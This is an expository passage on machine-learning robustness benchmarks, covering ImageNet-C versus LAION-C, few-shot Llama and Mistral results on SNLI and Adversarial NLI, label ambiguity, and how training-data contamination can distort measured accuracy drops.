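In the LAION-C paper, Li and colleagues report much higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than the 25.5% that Huang and colleagues measured. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even for strong distortions, and they conclude that the set has become too easy. However, they tested larger models, many of which had also trained on ImageNet, and used 16 categories instead of 1,000. Blur and noise are common on the web, but a small CLIP model that has presumably seen many blurred photographs still can't reliably tell 1,000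 categories apart in them, so familiarity with a distortion helps less than the argument about web data implies.

### Large language models on SNLI and Adversarial NLI

Methods for language tasks changed in a similar way. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on training pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI, and often scored far lower on other inference data. A large language model learns from general web text and then receives the task as a question, sometimes with a few solved examples. These few-shot examples do not change the model's weights.

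In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models trained on web-scale data. The test sets were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI and a set about plausible explanations. The models were three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models, all without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. Each question listed the possible answers as lettered choices, and the letter the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

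With no solved examples, the models did poorly on every set except the one about explanations. One example improved their scores a lot, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models then scored between 80% and 90% on some sets, but none exceeded 70% on Adversarial NLI.

That gap is much smaller than RoBERTa's. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI and 22.1% on the third round of Adversarial NLI. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because crowdworkers wrote those pairs to fool RoBERTa, and a different model will share fewer of its mistakes. The newer models may also have learned from the solved examples what Adversarial NLI's pairs are like. But the larger Llama and Mistral models scored much higher than a BERT trained for the task, so they probably read the passages better too.

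A drop is harder to interpret for these models. SNLI was in-distribution for RoBERTa, but for a model that has never trained on SNLI, both SNLI and Adversarial NLI are out-of-distribution. If such a model scores 15 points lower on Adversarial NLI, the simplest explanation is that Adversarial NLI is harder. Someone would have to test people on it to learn whether they also find it harder, because the human checks done when the dataset was built only confirmed the labels.

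Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one of these pairs, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. The models were most accurate on the pairs that people agreed about. This ambiguity limits what further gains on such a benchmark could show, as with the SNLI example of the boy who reaches for a balloon.

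Models still differ from people in how they spread probability across the labels, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model that gives the balloon pair's official label a probability of 98% is scored as correct, although only two thirds of people would agree with that label. Madaan and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the answers of 100 people per pair. Larger models came closer to the human spread of answers, but they were still much further from it than one group of people was from another.

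### Test items in the training data

A benchmark that has been on the web for years may end up in a web-scale model's training data, answers included. Researchers call this contamination. It can distort a drop in either direction. Let *c* be the share of a test set's items that the model has seen, and *g* the number of points by which having seen them raises accuracy on those items. Then

measured drop = true drop + *c*₁*g*₁ − *c*₂*g*₂

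where 1 stands for the original test set and 2 for the new one. Suppose a model has seen 10% of the original items, which makes it 20 points more accurate on them, and none of the new ones. A true drop of 5 points will then look like 7. If it has seen the new items and not the old, the same true drop will look like 3.

Having copies of test images in the training data appears to have had little effect on CLIP's scores. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for copies of images from 35 test sets. They found none for nine of the sets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Accuracy on all images differed from accuracy on the images without a copy by more than 0.1 points for only seven sets, and never by more than 0.6. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M. Even if a model classifies 69% of those images correctly and just under half of the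 rest, they raise its score by less than a point.

Models trained on ImageNet have also seen near-copies of some test images. About 2.7% of the validation images have a near-copy in ImageNet's training set, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M. If a ResNet-101 got all of that 2.7% right because of the overlap, its 76.2% validation accuracy would be inflated by at most about two thirds of a point, and so would its measured drops on new test sets.

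Text is harder to check. For their inference benchmarks, Madaan and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the training data, then compared accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the items with little or no overlap. They found virtually no inflation in accuracy. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI did overlap with the training data, but they suspect this was because the premises come from public sources, and a premise alone doesn't reveal the answer.

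This is reassuring, but the team ran the check on models it had trained from scratch for the purpose, not on the finished Llama and Mistral models whose scores it reports. The method is also better at finding copied premises than copied hypotheses, because many of SNLI's hypotheses are barely eight tokens long. On Adversarial NLI, it flagged nearly every item, which left too few clean ones for a useful comparison.

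Of the three benchmarks, SQuAD is the most likely to overlap with web-scale training data. Its passages come from Wikipedia, and its questions and answers are public except for those in the hidden test set. Web-scale models also train on the kinds of text that Miller and colleagues chose as new sources, such as newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. BERT and its relatives, trained on narrower text, lost about ten points more than people did on the posts and reviews. A language model trained on millions of reviews does not face the same shift, so we can't assume it would show the same gap. Even if it scored equally well on reviews and Wikipedia, researchers would still need to find out whether it had learned to read both or had seen some of the questions during training.
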